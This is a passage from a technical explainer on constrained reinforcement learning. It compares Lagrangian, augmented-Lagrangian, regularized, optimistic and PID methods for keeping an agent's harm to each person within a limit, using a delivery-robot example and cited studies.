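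Although merging the stored policies into one would be easier, averaging their network parameters doesn't work. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of deep networks does not simply average their behaviour.

Averaging the action probabilities in each state can also fail when a task has more than one step. In the monitoring example, suppose the agent follows the policy of returning home for two-thirds of a long run, and the policy of staying in each monitored region for one-sixth of the run. It then spends a third of its time in every region, as required. But the agent stays in region 1 after arriving there only under the policy for staying in that region, which has a weight of one-sixth. Under the averaged policy, it therefore stays in region 1 with probability 1/6, and spends only about 27% of its time in each monitored region.

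The correct calculation weights each policy by the time it spends in the state. The returning policy and the staying policy each account for half of the agent's total time in region 1, so the merged policy should stay with probability 1/2, which recovers the fair coin. But in a large environment nobody knows these time shares exactly, so a program would have to estimate them or train a new network to imitate the mixture.

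### Giving the multipliers to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a single network that receives the multipliers as part of its input, alongside the state of the environment. This is called state augmentation. During training, the program draws random multipliers and teaches the network to maximize the reward that they define. It doesn't update the multipliers by dual ascent at this stage. Once the agent is in use, dual ascent begins:

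```
start with multipliers λ
repeat for as long as the agent is in use:
    act for T_0 steps with the policy π(action | state, λ)
    for each person i:
        J_i = average harm to person i over those steps
        λ_i = max(0, λ_i + η (J_i − d_i))
```

Each multiplier now records past harm above the limit, and the policy switches when a multiplier gets large enough. The network has already learned what to do at each setting of the multipliers, so it can switch immediately instead of after several thousand rounds.

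In a larger test, the agent moved around a square area with four zones and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. After a million training iterations, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. This is good evidence that the cycle can meet several limits at once. But the agent had no other task, and the requirements added up to only half of its time, so the test provides little evidence of how much reward the agent would give up to meet them.

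The starting multipliers matter to the people affected. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start them at zero when the agent goes into use, which is valid under a theorem about long-run averages. For the robot, starting at zero would mean repeating the first 14 rounds of the table's run, which include no detours. If the multipliers start at 4 and 3 instead, the robot passes A in three of the first ten rounds, passes B in two and takes the detour in five. A designer could find suitable starting values by running the dual updates in a simulator first.

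The method also requires measuring the harm to each person for as long as the agent is in use, so gaps in the data can weaken someone's protection even after training.

### Five robots and six zones

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated team of five robots patrolling six zones in a university building. At least one robot had to be in each zone for a set share of the time, from 10% in the least demanding zone to 60% in the most demanding. The shares add up to 210%, too much for one robot, and five robots cannot occupy all six zones at once.

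Fixed multipliers would fail here for the same reason as before. A robot that can cover only one of two zones at a time always chooses the one with the higher weight. If the weights are equal, covering just one zone gives as much reward as alternating between them. Agorio and colleagues therefore deliberately let the multipliers cycle. Each robot saw only its own position and kept its own copy of the six multipliers. The robots reported which zones had been covered by sending one-bit messages to any others within range.

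In five runs of 40,000 steps, every zone got its required share. Four robots spent most of their time in one zone each, and the fifth divided its time between the two least demanding zones. But some requirements were not met when robots separated by a wall could exchange messages only at distances below about 4 metres.

Because messages arrive late or not at all, the robots' copies of the multipliers can drift apart. To limit this, each update first shrinks the old multiplier by a small fraction α, but this also shrinks multipliers whose requirements are still unmet. Agorio and colleagues prove that every long-run average comes within √(αM) of its requirement with probability 1, where M is the number of requirements. In their experiment α was 0.01 and M was 6, so the margin is about 0.24. That is larger than the requirement itself for two of the zones, which makes the theorem less encouraging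 than the simulations.

A designer can make up for the margin by tightening every requirement by the same amount, which for harm limits would mean lowering each person's limit. With the same α and 100 people, the margin would be 1, which is the whole range of a harm measured between 0 and 1, so α would have to be much smaller.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* adds the accumulated violation, rather than a multiplier, to the policy's input. At each step, the agent loses reward equal to the increase in a penalty on that running total. The penalty is zero when the total is zero or negative, quadratic for small positive totals, and linear for larger ones. Its slope acts like a multiplier that grows with past violations up to a fixed maximum. The reward function never changes, so the agent faces one fixed learning problem, whereas ordinary dual updates keep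 changing the reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that both the lost reward and the accumulated violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. However, the running total can go negative, so periods of low harm still offset harmful ones.

### When harm comes in turns

The cycle may be worse for the household than one would expect from its average. If each round lasts a month, every trip passes household A's door for a month, then it has two quiet months, then another month of constant disturbance. An average limit of 0.3 allows this, but the same limit applied to each month does not.

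Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, make the same distinction for benefits. They compare two ways to send 40,000 vaccines to each of two countries over four months. One plan supplies the first country for two months and then the second, while the other sends each country 10,000 a month. Under the first plan, the second country waits two months for any protection. They therefore separate long-term fairness, judged at the end, from periodic fairness, judged at regular intervals. Both judgments depend on what has already happened, so a fair policy may need a memory of it.

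In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) use policies that respond to a cycling multiplier to keep a power grid's average demand under one shared limit. They note that average limits suit resource management, where short spikes are acceptable. Short spikes in harm to a person are often unacceptable.

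Radiation protection limits both a worker's average dose and the dose in any single year. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, the recommended limit is 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) per year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. A worker who receives 50 in each of two years and nothing in the other three meets both limits, but receiving the same total in one year would break the yearly cap even though the average is unchanged.

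How badly a cycle breaks a periodic limit depends on the length of a round. The earlier bound on the signed total has a version for any stretch of rounds:

total harm above the limit ≤ (λ at the end − λ at the start) / η.

Once the robot has settled into its cycle, A's multiplier stays between 3.8 and 4.7, so the robot can't exceed A's allowance by more than 0.9 of a round over any stretch of rounds. That is most of a month's trips if a round is a month, but less than one pass if a round is a single trip.

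With single-trip rounds and 100 trips a day, the robot passes A exactly 30 times a day once it has settled. A robot that draws its route at random for each trip also averages 30, but it exceeds 30 on about 45% of days and 40 on about 1%. A fast cycle can therefore keep to a daily limit better than random draws when the harm is frequent and easy to count. The cycle requires a policy that can switch as soon as the multipliers change, which ordinary primal-dual training doesn't provide.

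When injuries are rare, drawing a stored policy for each episode works better than continuing to update the multipliers. If the program records 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, a person's multiplier rises only after that person is hurt and falls during every safe round. The agent therefore becomes careful after an injury and gradually less careful until the next one. Drawing a stored policy keeps the expected risk the same in every episode. Updating the multipliers from predicted risk instead of recorded injuries would also help, if the predictions are good.

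None of these methods guarantees a hard cap. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does so by adding the accumulated harm to the state and allowing an action only if it is certain to keep the total within the cap. With a cap of 30 passes a day, the robot could not use the route past A after its thirtieth pass until the next day. The rule works only if the worst harm each action can do is known and an allowed action always remains. It also forbids any action with even a tiny chance of exceeding the cap, so it suits countable disturbances better than accidents.

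A ban on certain actions can also be written as an ordinary limit on an expected value. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) does this by limiting the expected number of forbidden actions to zero. But no policy can then be strictly below the limit, so the Slater condition fails and the usual bound on the multipliers no longer applies.

The table shows which kinds of limit each approach can meet, assuming that training has succeeded and the measurements are accurate.

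| What the agent uses | Long-run average | Expected harm in each period | Hard cap in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest policy in a training cycle | No | No | No |
| One stored policy, drawn once and kept | Only on average over the draw | Only on average over the draw | No |
| A stored policy drawn for each episode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multipliers as an input, updated during use | Yes | Nearly, if the period covers many rounds | No |
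| Accumulated violation as an input, with a bounded penalty | Yes | Not guaranteed | No |
| Remaining budget as an input, with unaffordable actions blocked | Yes, if the budgets add up to the average | Yes | Yes, if worst-case harms are known |

A limit with two parts, like the one for radiation workers, may need two of these methods at once. Multipliers can control the average while a separate budget blocks actions that would break the yearly cap. The mobile-network system of Jeong, Ko and Hong already uses a multiplier for each user during training and blocks actions during deployment, although both methods apply to the same handover budget.

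## Augmented Lagrangians and regularized multipliers

At the right multipliers, all of the delivery robot's routes tie, so plain dual ascent keeps switching between them. A designer who wants to install one ordinary policy needs a training method whose last iterate, the final policy it produces, is close to the right one. Several methods achieve this by changing the objective to remove the tie, or by changing the updates so that the oscillations die out.

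### One quadratic term per person

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violations to the ordinary Lagrangian. For upper limits on harm it reads

L_c(π, λ) = R(π) − (1/2c) Σ_i ( [λ_i + c(J_i(π) − d_i)]₊² − λ_i² ),

where [x]₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the designer chooses the penalty strength c > 0. While the bracket is positive, person i's term equals λ_i(J_i − d_i) + (c/2)(J_i − d_i)², which is the usual penalty plus a quadratic one. Once person i's harm is more than λ_i/c below the limit, the bracket is zero and the policy gains nothing from reducing that harm further.

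Training alternates two steps. It finds the policy that maximizes L_c with the multipliers fixed, and then it updates each multiplier:

λ_i ← [λ_i + c(J_i − d_i)]₊.

This is dual ascent with step size c. The gradient of L_c shows why c is a good choice of step:

∇L_c = ∇R − Σ_i [λ_i + c(J_i − d_i)]₊ ∇J_i.

At the maximum, this gradient is zero and the brackets equal the new multipliers. The policy that training just found therefore already balances reward against harm at those multipliers.

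During the policy step, the weight on person i's harm rises by c for each extra unit of harm, even before the multiplier is updated. This immediate increase damps swings in the same way as the proportional term of a PID controller, with c as the proportional gain.

Each person needs their own quadratic term. If the designer instead squares the sum (a − 0.3) + (b − 0.2), a robot with a = 0.5 and b = 0 gets no penalty, because household A is 0.2 above its limit and household B is 0.2 below, and the two cancel. Clipping each violation at zero before adding prevents this, but then everyone above their limit gets the same weight, c times the total excess. Starting from zero multipliers with c = 20, the robot would choose a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, which puts the whole excess on household A because the route past A saves more time.

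The method is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad, 2018), written in 2004, combined augmented Lagrangians with policy gradients for CMDPs with several constraints. Its motivating application was admission control in wireless networks, where the constraints are guarantees of service quality.

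### The two households in two rounds

Take c = 20 and start both multipliers at zero. The robot maximizes

4a + 3b − 10[a − 0.3]₊² − 10[b − 0.2]₊².

Setting the slopes to zero gives 4 = 20(a − 0.3) and 3 = 20(b − 0.2), so a = 0.5 and b = 0.35, and the remaining 15% of trips take the detour. After one update, the multipliers are 20 × 0.2 = 4 for household A and 20 × 0.15 = 3 for household B, which are exactly the correct values. In the second round, the weight on A's harm is 4 + 20(a − 0.3). Setting this equal to the 4 minutes that the route saves gives a = 0.3, and the same calculation for B gives b = 0.2. This second policy is the only maximizer, so there is no longer a tie, and it meets both limits exactly.

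In the first round, household A's harm is 0.2 above its limit and household B's is 0.15 above. A larger c shrinks these violations, for example to 0.02 and 0.015 when c = 200. A smaller c can require another round. With c = 10, the policies are (0.6, 0.4), then (0.4, 0.3), then (0.3, 0.2).

A large c also causes problems. Gradient steps on a must be shorter than 2/c to be stable, and the update multiplies measurement noise by c. In a batch of 20 trips, the measured share of trips past A has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when the true share is 0.3. With c = 20, this noise moves the multiplier by about 2, which is half its correct value.

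The example also solves each round's policy problem exactly, which deep reinforcement learning does not do. Suppose only household A has a limit, the robot starts by passing A on every trip, and each round allows five gradient steps of size 0.01. The first policy then reaches only a = 0.66 instead of 0.5, and the multiplier rises to 7.3 instead of 4. Two rounds later A's harm has dropped to 0.19, and in round six it is above the limit again, at 0.316. The swings are mild and die out quickly, but the method no longer reaches the solution in two rounds.

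### A guarantee for the last policy

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the method's final policy converges in a finite CMDP with any number of constraints. After T multiplier updates, both the lost reward and each violation are at most proportional to 1/√T. Unlike the regularized methods below, this method has no bias remaining as T grows, because the quadratic penalty vanishes as harm reaches its limit.

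The augmented Lagrangian is not concave in the policy, so it could be hard to maximize. But it is concave in the policy's time shares, which the proof uses, as the proof of zero duality gap did. The algorithm never computes these shares. In each state, it raises the probabilities of actions with a high value, computed from reward minus weighted harm, and then projects the result onto valid probabilities. The weights depend on current harm, so the reward that the policy maximizes changes at every step, and the standard theory for fixed rewards does not apply directly.

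Their multiplier step is half the classical one. For the robot with c = 20, A's violation would then halve each round (0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on), and A's harm would never drop below the limit. The multiplier of someone whose harm is far below their limit also halves each round instead of falling to zero at once.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation because round t must solve its policy problem to an error proportional to 1/t², which takes a number of gradient evaluations proportional to t². The total grows like T³, or 1/ε⁶ for a final error of ε, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes up to a million times as much computation. The number of policy steps per round also grows roughly in proportion to the number of limits if c stays fixed. The proof assumes that an episode can start in any state, which isn't true of a robot that leaves the same depot every morning. The bound gets much worse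 as the probability of the rarest starting state falls.

With policies built from a fixed set of features, the theorem allows an approximation error of only about ε¹⁶. Ignoring constants, that is about 10⁻¹⁶ for ε = 0.1, which no realistic set of features would achieve.

The tests were more encouraging than the bounds. On a 21-state grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff too often, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the augmented method moved smoothly to the optimal policy. The tuned version used only ten multiplier updates, with 100 policy steps between them. Two regularized methods also settled without noticeable oscillation. The regularized method of Müller and colleagues did not reach the optimal policy.

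The advantage largely disappeared when Lu and colleagues trained neural networks on three simulated robots with a speed-related cost and a limit of 25. On the four-legged Ant, the augmented version of PPO earned a reward of 3,043 and ended 2.4 above the limit on average, while plain Lagrangian PPO earned 3,224 and ended 5 below it. A second augmented version, built on a newer policy algorithm, earned 3,202 and ended 2.7 below. On the other two robots, the augmented and plain versions earned nearly the same reward. The neural versions allowed only ten policy updates per round and used a separately tuned multiplier step, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they lack the theoretical version's benefit of having one less setting to tune.

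### Regularizing the policy and the multipliers

Another way to break the tie is to reward the policy for randomness by adding τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In the robot example, each route's probability is then proportional to exp(net minutes/τ), so the multipliers determine the policy. With τ = 0.1, multipliers of 4.05 and 3.09 produce a = 0.3 and b = 0.2. The policy is still sensitive to the multipliers, however. If A's multiplier were 0.1 too low, A's share of trips would rise from 0.30 to 0.54.

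Most regularized methods also add (μ/2)Σ_i λ_i² to the function that the multipliers minimize. The update becomes

λ_i ← [(1 − ημ)λ_i + η(J_i − d_i)]₊,

so each multiplier shrinks slightly in every round, which damps its swings. The price is a bias. An active multiplier comes to rest only when J_i − d_i = μλ_i, which amounts to permission to exceed the limit by that much. With μ = 0.01, household A ends up at 0.34 instead of 0.30 and household B at 0.23 instead of 0.20. Entropy costs nothing in this example, because the two limits already fix the policy, but in general it loses reward in proportion to τ.

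In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in October 2026, Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which computes a nearly exact best response to the multipliers before each multiplier update, and replace that computation with a single policy step. One step is enough because the multipliers change very little each round, so the previous policy is already close to the next best response and the step keeps it close. The algorithm ends by freezing the multipliers and running a few more policy steps to obtain the final policy. Without entropy regularization, these last steps could return any of the policies tied for best response to the frozen multipliers.

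A good starting policy makes the tracking more accurate. If training first solves the problem almost exactly for the initial multipliers, using n policy steps per round requires total work of about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2ⁿ). The exponent is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three, so the first few steps provide most of the benefit of a full inner loop.

The table compares the proven worst cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. All five results cover several constraints at once.

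| Method | Gradient evaluations for ten times the accuracy | Main condition or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | × 1,000,000 | Episodes must be able to start in every state |
| Regularized dual descent with a full inner loop | × 100 | Nearly exact best response in every round |
| The same with one policy step per round | × 100,000 | Very small multiplier steps |
| The same with one policy step and a good start | × 3,200 | Nearly exact solution of the first problem |
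| Regularized method of Müller and colleagues | × 10,000,000,000 | Episodes of fixed length |

The October results need only the Slater condition, so they apply to the robot that always leaves from the same depot. But to reach an error of ε, the designer has to set both τ and μ in proportion to ε and shrink the multiplier step with them. In basic dual descent, without the quadratic term, the step is τ(1 − γ)³/m for m limits. With τ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and 100 people, that is 10⁻⁹, far too small for practical training. Lu and colleagues tuned the settings by search in their experiments, and the one-step version then converged faster than the augmented Lagrangian and the other methods they tried. They tested only small problems with a finite number of states and left large control tasks to future work.

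### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods leave the objective alone and change the direction of each step. They replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which extrapolates the recent change. For a multiplier this gives

λ_i ← [λ_i + η(2J_i − J_i,prev − d_i)]₊,

where J_i,prev is the harm in the previous round. This is a PI controller whose two gains both equal η. Moskovitz and colleagues make the policy optimistic as well, and call the method ReLOAD.

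They prove that making only one side optimistic is not enough in general. In the game L = xy with a step size of 0.1, one optimistic side cuts the outward drift from about 0.5% per round to about 0.005%, so the pair circles almost indefinitely. With both sides optimistic, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 0.5% per round. (A proportional gain larger than η would damp the swings from the multiplier's side alone, so this does not contradict the success of PI control.)

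ReLOAD has no regularization term, so its ideal form has no bias. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that its last iterate converges when the program works directly with time shares and the step size is below ½, but they state no rate for CMDPs. The theorem does not extend to neural networks. With neural networks, each update uses a different sample of states, so subtracting the previous gradient would mix a change in the policy with a change in the data. ReLOAD instead keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates the old and new networks on the same sample. If each person had a separate value network, the program would have to store two networks per person. The method also needs a limit on how far each update can move the policy, because without one it failed to converge even on a problem with two states.

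In the ball-catching game described earlier, the ReLOAD agent stayed on the right until the last moment, made one short trip to the left and caught the ball within its limit. The walking robot with a height limit learned to move forward on its knees.

Moskovitz and colleagues then chose five control tasks with limits that made standard agents oscillate. They scored each agent by its reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD scored higher than plain Lagrangian training and PID control on all five. It also beat an agent trained with a fixed multiplier, set to the average final value from the plain Lagrangian runs, as one would expect if the right multiplier alone does not determine the policy. The tasks were selected for oscillation, so they show how ReLOAD performs when swings are severe, and each had only one constraint. ReLOAD also converged on the cliff grid, but only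 after rapid early swings.

### Solving for the multiplier in each batch

Structural dual adaptation, the method of Yu and colleagues that computes the multiplier afresh from each batch, starts from a different diagnosis. For a fixed policy, the ordinary Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier. Its exact minimizer is therefore zero when harm is below the limit and the highest permitted value when harm is above it. They replace the linear function with a curved one that has a single minimum:

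g(λ) = T log E[exp((R − λC)/T)] + λ(d − J) + λ²/(2k).

Here R and C are the total reward and harm in one episode, E is the average over episodes, J is the average harm, and the designer chooses T and k. Minimizing g gives the rule described earlier, λ = k(J + m − d), where m is an average of harm that gives more weight to episodes with a high R − λC. The program finds the minimum by ternary search, which discards a third of the remaining range at each step. Fifteen steps narrow the range to about 0.2% of its original width, and there is no multiplier step size to tune.

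The value that needs tuning is now k. If only household A has a limit and each episode is one trip, the robot mixes routes only when the multiplier is about 4. At that value both routes have the same R − λC, so m equals J, and the formula gives 4 = k(2J − 0.3). With k = 10, household A's harm settles at 0.35, above its limit of 0.3. With k = 20, it settles at 0.25, leaving some of the allowance unused. Harm settles at the limit only with k = 13.3, and computing that value requires already knowing that the multiplier is 4.

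In the general bounds too, if the ceiling on the multiplier is high enough, the remaining violation is at most proportional to 1/k, while the bound on lost reward grows with k. The convergence proof also limits how large k can be, because it requires the multiplier's response to the policy times the policy's response to the multiplier to be less than 1, so a designer may have to accept a larger possible violation to guarantee convergence. The method covers only one constraint. Ternary search works on one variable at a time, so many interacting multipliers would need a different solver.

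### Augmented and PID methods on the same tasks

*CSPO* proposes a variant of the augmented Lagrangian and compares it with plain, augmented and PID versions of PPO. Its penalty acts only above the limit, where the weight on harm becomes

λ + α(J − d)/|∇J|².

α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that one correction is meant to remove. Dividing by the squared length of the harm gradient makes the extra penalty weaker where a small change in the policy changes harm a lot, and stronger where it changes harm very little.

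The comparison used nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. The table shows the reward near the end of training for eight of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. Each figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Task | Plain Lagrangian | Augmented | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 3,134 (24.3) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
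| Humanoid, speed | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,093 (25.3) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper, speed | 607 (22.6) | 1,230 (23.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer, speed | 64 (30.5) | 75 (2.6) | 67 (24.7) | 91 (4.8) |
| Car, goal | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Point robot, button | 9.1 (24.1) | 9.0 (25.2) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
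| Point robot, goal | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.1 (24.3) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

PID earned more reward than the augmented method on four of the five speed tasks, although the confidence intervals overlap for Hopper. On the three navigation tasks, the augmented method earned about four to six times as much as PID. A quadratic penalty and a proportional term have very similar effects, so a gap this large probably comes from the settings. Plain dual ascent also did well on navigation, which suggests that these PID gains suited the speed tasks but not the navigation tasks. The augmented method had no consistent lead over plain dual ascent, in line with the neural-network results of Lu and colleagues.

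CSPO achieved higher reward than the standard augmented method on all eight tasks, but it used α = 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so part of its lead may come from tuning. It also took longer to end violations where harm responded strongly to the policy, averaging 6.2 training epochs on the Humanoid task, compared with 2.3 where harm responded weakly.

Dividing by |∇J|² could be useful with many people, because it makes the extra correction independent of the units of harm. The standard augmented Lagrangian needs a separate c for each person, or a common scale for everyone's harm. *CSPO* gives a formula with a separate correction for each constraint but tests only single-cost tasks. Like gradient matching, the division can also produce a huge and erratic penalty for a person whom the policy hardly affects. The published code caps and smooths the factor to keep it stable.

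## How people's multipliers interact through a shared policy

*CSPO*'s correction adjusts each person's penalty only for the size of that person's own harm gradient, even though one change in the policy usually affects many people. For example, a route that avoids one house tends to avoid its neighbours too, but a detour around one street can send the robot down another.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* notes that each multiplier's update depends only on its own constraint, so the multipliers affect each other only through the policy.

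### One oscillator for each pattern of violations

The one-person model, in which harm moves like a weight on a spring, extends to N people. Let the reward be −(h/2)|θ − θ₀|², so that h again sets how hard the reward pulls the policy parameters θ toward their favourite values θ₀. Suppose that each person's harm changes linearly with θ, and that every limit is active, so no multiplier is clipped at zero. Put the harm gradients into a matrix G, one person per row, and let e be the list of everyone's J_i − d_i. Then

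θ̇ = h(θ₀ − θ) − Gᵀλ

λ̇ = αe

and, because e changes at the rate Gθ̇,

ë + hė + αGGᵀe = 0.

The entry of the matrix GGᵀ for persons i and j is the dot product of their harm gradients. If all gradients have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if every policy change affects both people equally, 0 if their harms respond to unrelated changes, and −1 if whatever helps one hurts the other by the same amount.

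Each eigenvector of GGᵀ is a pattern of violations that keeps its shape as it swings, such as everyone's violations rising together, or A's rising while B's falls. A pattern with eigenvalue s obeys the one-person equation with α replaced by αs, so its damping ratio is h/(2√(αs)). Patterns with larger eigenvalues therefore swing faster and have lower damping ratios.

The figures that follow come from this linearized calculation and not from a published study of harm limits. The underlying equations are standard, however. Qu and Li (2018), in *On the Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics*, study them for any number of linear constraints that must hold with equality. They prove that the distance to the solution shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt/2), where, for the quadratic reward above,

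τ = min( αs_min / 4h, hs_min / 4s_max )

and s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of GGᵀ. *Semi-Global Exponential Stability of Augmented Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics for Constrained Convex Optimization* (2019) has a related bound for upper limits and interprets a similar ratio as the "condition number" of the constraints. In both papers, the guaranteed speed falls as the eigenvalues spread apart.

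### A hundred neighbours

Suppose 100 people live along one road, with harm gradients of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 between any two of them. The pattern in which everyone's harm rises and falls together has eigenvalue 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1. The other 99 patterns are differences between people, with some above their limits and others below, and each has eigenvalue 0.1.

With h = 0.2 and α = 0.25, as in the one-person example, the damping ratio is 0.02 for the shared pattern, compared with 0.2 for one person. So each swing is about 94% as large as the one before, compared with 53% for one person.

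This happens because each neighbour needs only a small multiplier, but all the multipliers rise together. If everyone's harm would be 0.6 above the limit without penalties, the 100 multipliers need to sum to only about 0.13, barely more than the 0.12 that one person needs. Because all 100 respond to the same violation, their sum grows 100 times as fast as a single multiplier.

In continuous time, this speed also reduces the total violation. Starting from a violation of 0.6, the total is about 0.2 for each neighbour, compared with 2.2 for the person on their own, because the penalty arrives quickly and clipping at zero cuts off later swings. Real training moves in rounds, though, and the policy can't respond within a round. If a round lasts one unit of training time and the program updates the multipliers first, the linearized updates are stable only while αs is below 4 − 2h = 3.6. At these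 settings, they are stable with at most 15 such neighbours.

Slowing every multiplier by dividing α by 90.1 restores the shared pattern's damping ratio to 0.2, but it also makes differences between people shrink more slowly. A difference that shrinks to about a third of its size in 10 time units at the original rate takes about 720 at the reduced rate. Separate limits exist to protect someone whose harm is above their limit while the neighbours' average is exactly right, and that person would wait about 70 times as long for relief.

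The table shows the same calculation for 100 people with other overlaps.

| Cosine between any two people | Eigenvalue for everyone together | Eigenvalue for differences | Damping ratio for everyone together | Time to correct differences once α is reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 720 |

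Weak overlaps between many people's gradients can produce a large eigenvalue. For N gradients of length 1, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1 + (N − 1) times the average cosine, so with 1,000 people and an average cosine of 0.1, it is at least about 101. Slowing the multipliers still has little downside when the overlap is weak, because the eigenvalues for differences between people stay near 1.

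A program could also use two rates, a slow one for the average violation and the original one for each person's departure from the average. In the linearized model with a cosine of 0.9, this gives the shared pattern a damping ratio of 0.2 and still corrects differences between people in 10 time units. Real overlaps are less regular, so the program would have to estimate the main patterns in GGᵀ and update those estimates as the policy changes.

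Qu and Li's bound is too loose to predict any of this. For one person at the original settings, it guarantees that the distance to the solution shrinks to about a third within 40 time units, but the actual time is about 10. For the 100 neighbours, the guaranteed time rises to 36,000 units, while the actual time is still about 10.

Correcting each person's penalty separately still leaves the overlap. *CSPO*'s extra penalty is designed to remove a set fraction of one violation per correction, such as 85%. If 100 neighbours are equally far above their limits and each gets this correction, each correction also lowers the harm to the other 99. Without the caps in the published code, the corrections together would remove about 77 times the violation. *CSPO* lists handling several constraints at once as future work.

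### Proportional gain and the size of a policy step

A proportional term damps the shared pattern without slowing the corrections. With gain K_P, the equation for a pattern becomes

ÿ + (h + K_P s)ẏ + αsy = 0,

so patterns with large eigenvalues also receive the most friction. At K_P = 0.8, the shared pattern of the 100 neighbours no longer oscillates, and the damping ratio for differences rises from 0.63 to 0.89.

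A larger proportional gain K_P requires a shorter policy step. While the accumulated sums stay roughly constant, each policy update is an ordinary gradient step on a function with curvature h + K_P s, which is stable only if the step is shorter than 2/(h + K_P s). The longest stable step is 2 for one person with K_P = 0.8 and about 0.028 for the 100 neighbours. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* proves more generally that a larger proportional gain reduces oscillation but may make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that some directions need much shorter steps than others.

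Taking 70 short steps instead of one long one works only if the program measures everyone's harm again before each step. If it measures only once per round, the penalties stay fixed while the short steps add up to a long one. The same paper recommends an explicit augmented Lagrangian for programs that take several policy steps per multiplier update, but this too works only if the program re-estimates the harm during those steps.

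A smaller gain is usually the better compromise. For the 100 neighbours, K_P = 0.1 is almost enough to stop the shared pattern from oscillating and allows policy steps of up to about 0.2.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* describes a test in which a linear classifier had to separate two species of iris, with every training flower at least a set distance from the boundary. Each flower had its own multiplier, and all the multipliers acted on the same classifier. Gradient ascent, momentum and Adam all left the multipliers oscillating or far from their correct values. Only the PI controller reached those values, and it needed a proportional gain of at least 1. Larger proportional gains worked with a wider range of integral gains. This is good evidence that proportional control can settle many coupled multipliers, but the constraints were exact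 and noiseless, and the task involved no sequence of actions.

The paper's other encouraging result, that one proportional gain worked for every layer of an image classifier, is less relevant to per-person limits. Each layer's share of connections depends on that layer's own settings, so the constraint gradients hardly overlap, GGᵀ is nearly diagonal, and each multiplier behaves as if it were the only one.

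### When protecting one person harms another

Now suppose that every trip must pass one of two households. A fraction x of trips passes A and the rest pass B, so the harms are x and 1 − x. The harm gradients are exact opposites, and the eigenvalues of GGᵀ are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue of 2 belongs to the seesaw pattern, in which one household's harm rises as the other's falls. The eigenvalue of 0 belongs to the sum of the two harms, which is always 1 whatever the policy does. (If the limits add up to less than 1, no policy can meet both, and the multipliers rise without end.)

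Let A's limit be 0.4 and B's 0.7, and let the reward pull toward x = 1, with h and α as before. At the solution, x is 0.4, A's limit is active, and B's harm is 0.6, which is within its limit. Training starts at x = 1, and A's multiplier brings x down to 0.4. By then the multiplier is far too high, as in the one-person example, so x keeps falling. Once x drops below 0.3, B's harm exceeds its limit and B's multiplier starts to rise, but x doesn't start increasing again until it has fallen to 0.12, where B's harm is 0.88.

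With one person, overshooting below the harm limit only reduces reward. When reducing one person's harm raises another's, the overshoot harms the other person, even if their own limit does not bind at the solution. The second multiplier does help by cutting the swing short, so A's next violation peaks at 0.49 instead of 0.57.

Most conflicts are partial. If the cosine between two people's gradients is −0.9, some policy changes help both, but slowly, because each person's penalty undoes 90% of what the other's achieves. The pattern in which both are above their limits has an eigenvalue of 0.1. To lower both people's harm by 0.6, each multiplier has to reach 1.2, ten times what one person needs alone. High multipliers can therefore come from a conflict between people as well as from a valuable task.

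### When two people are harmed in exactly the same way

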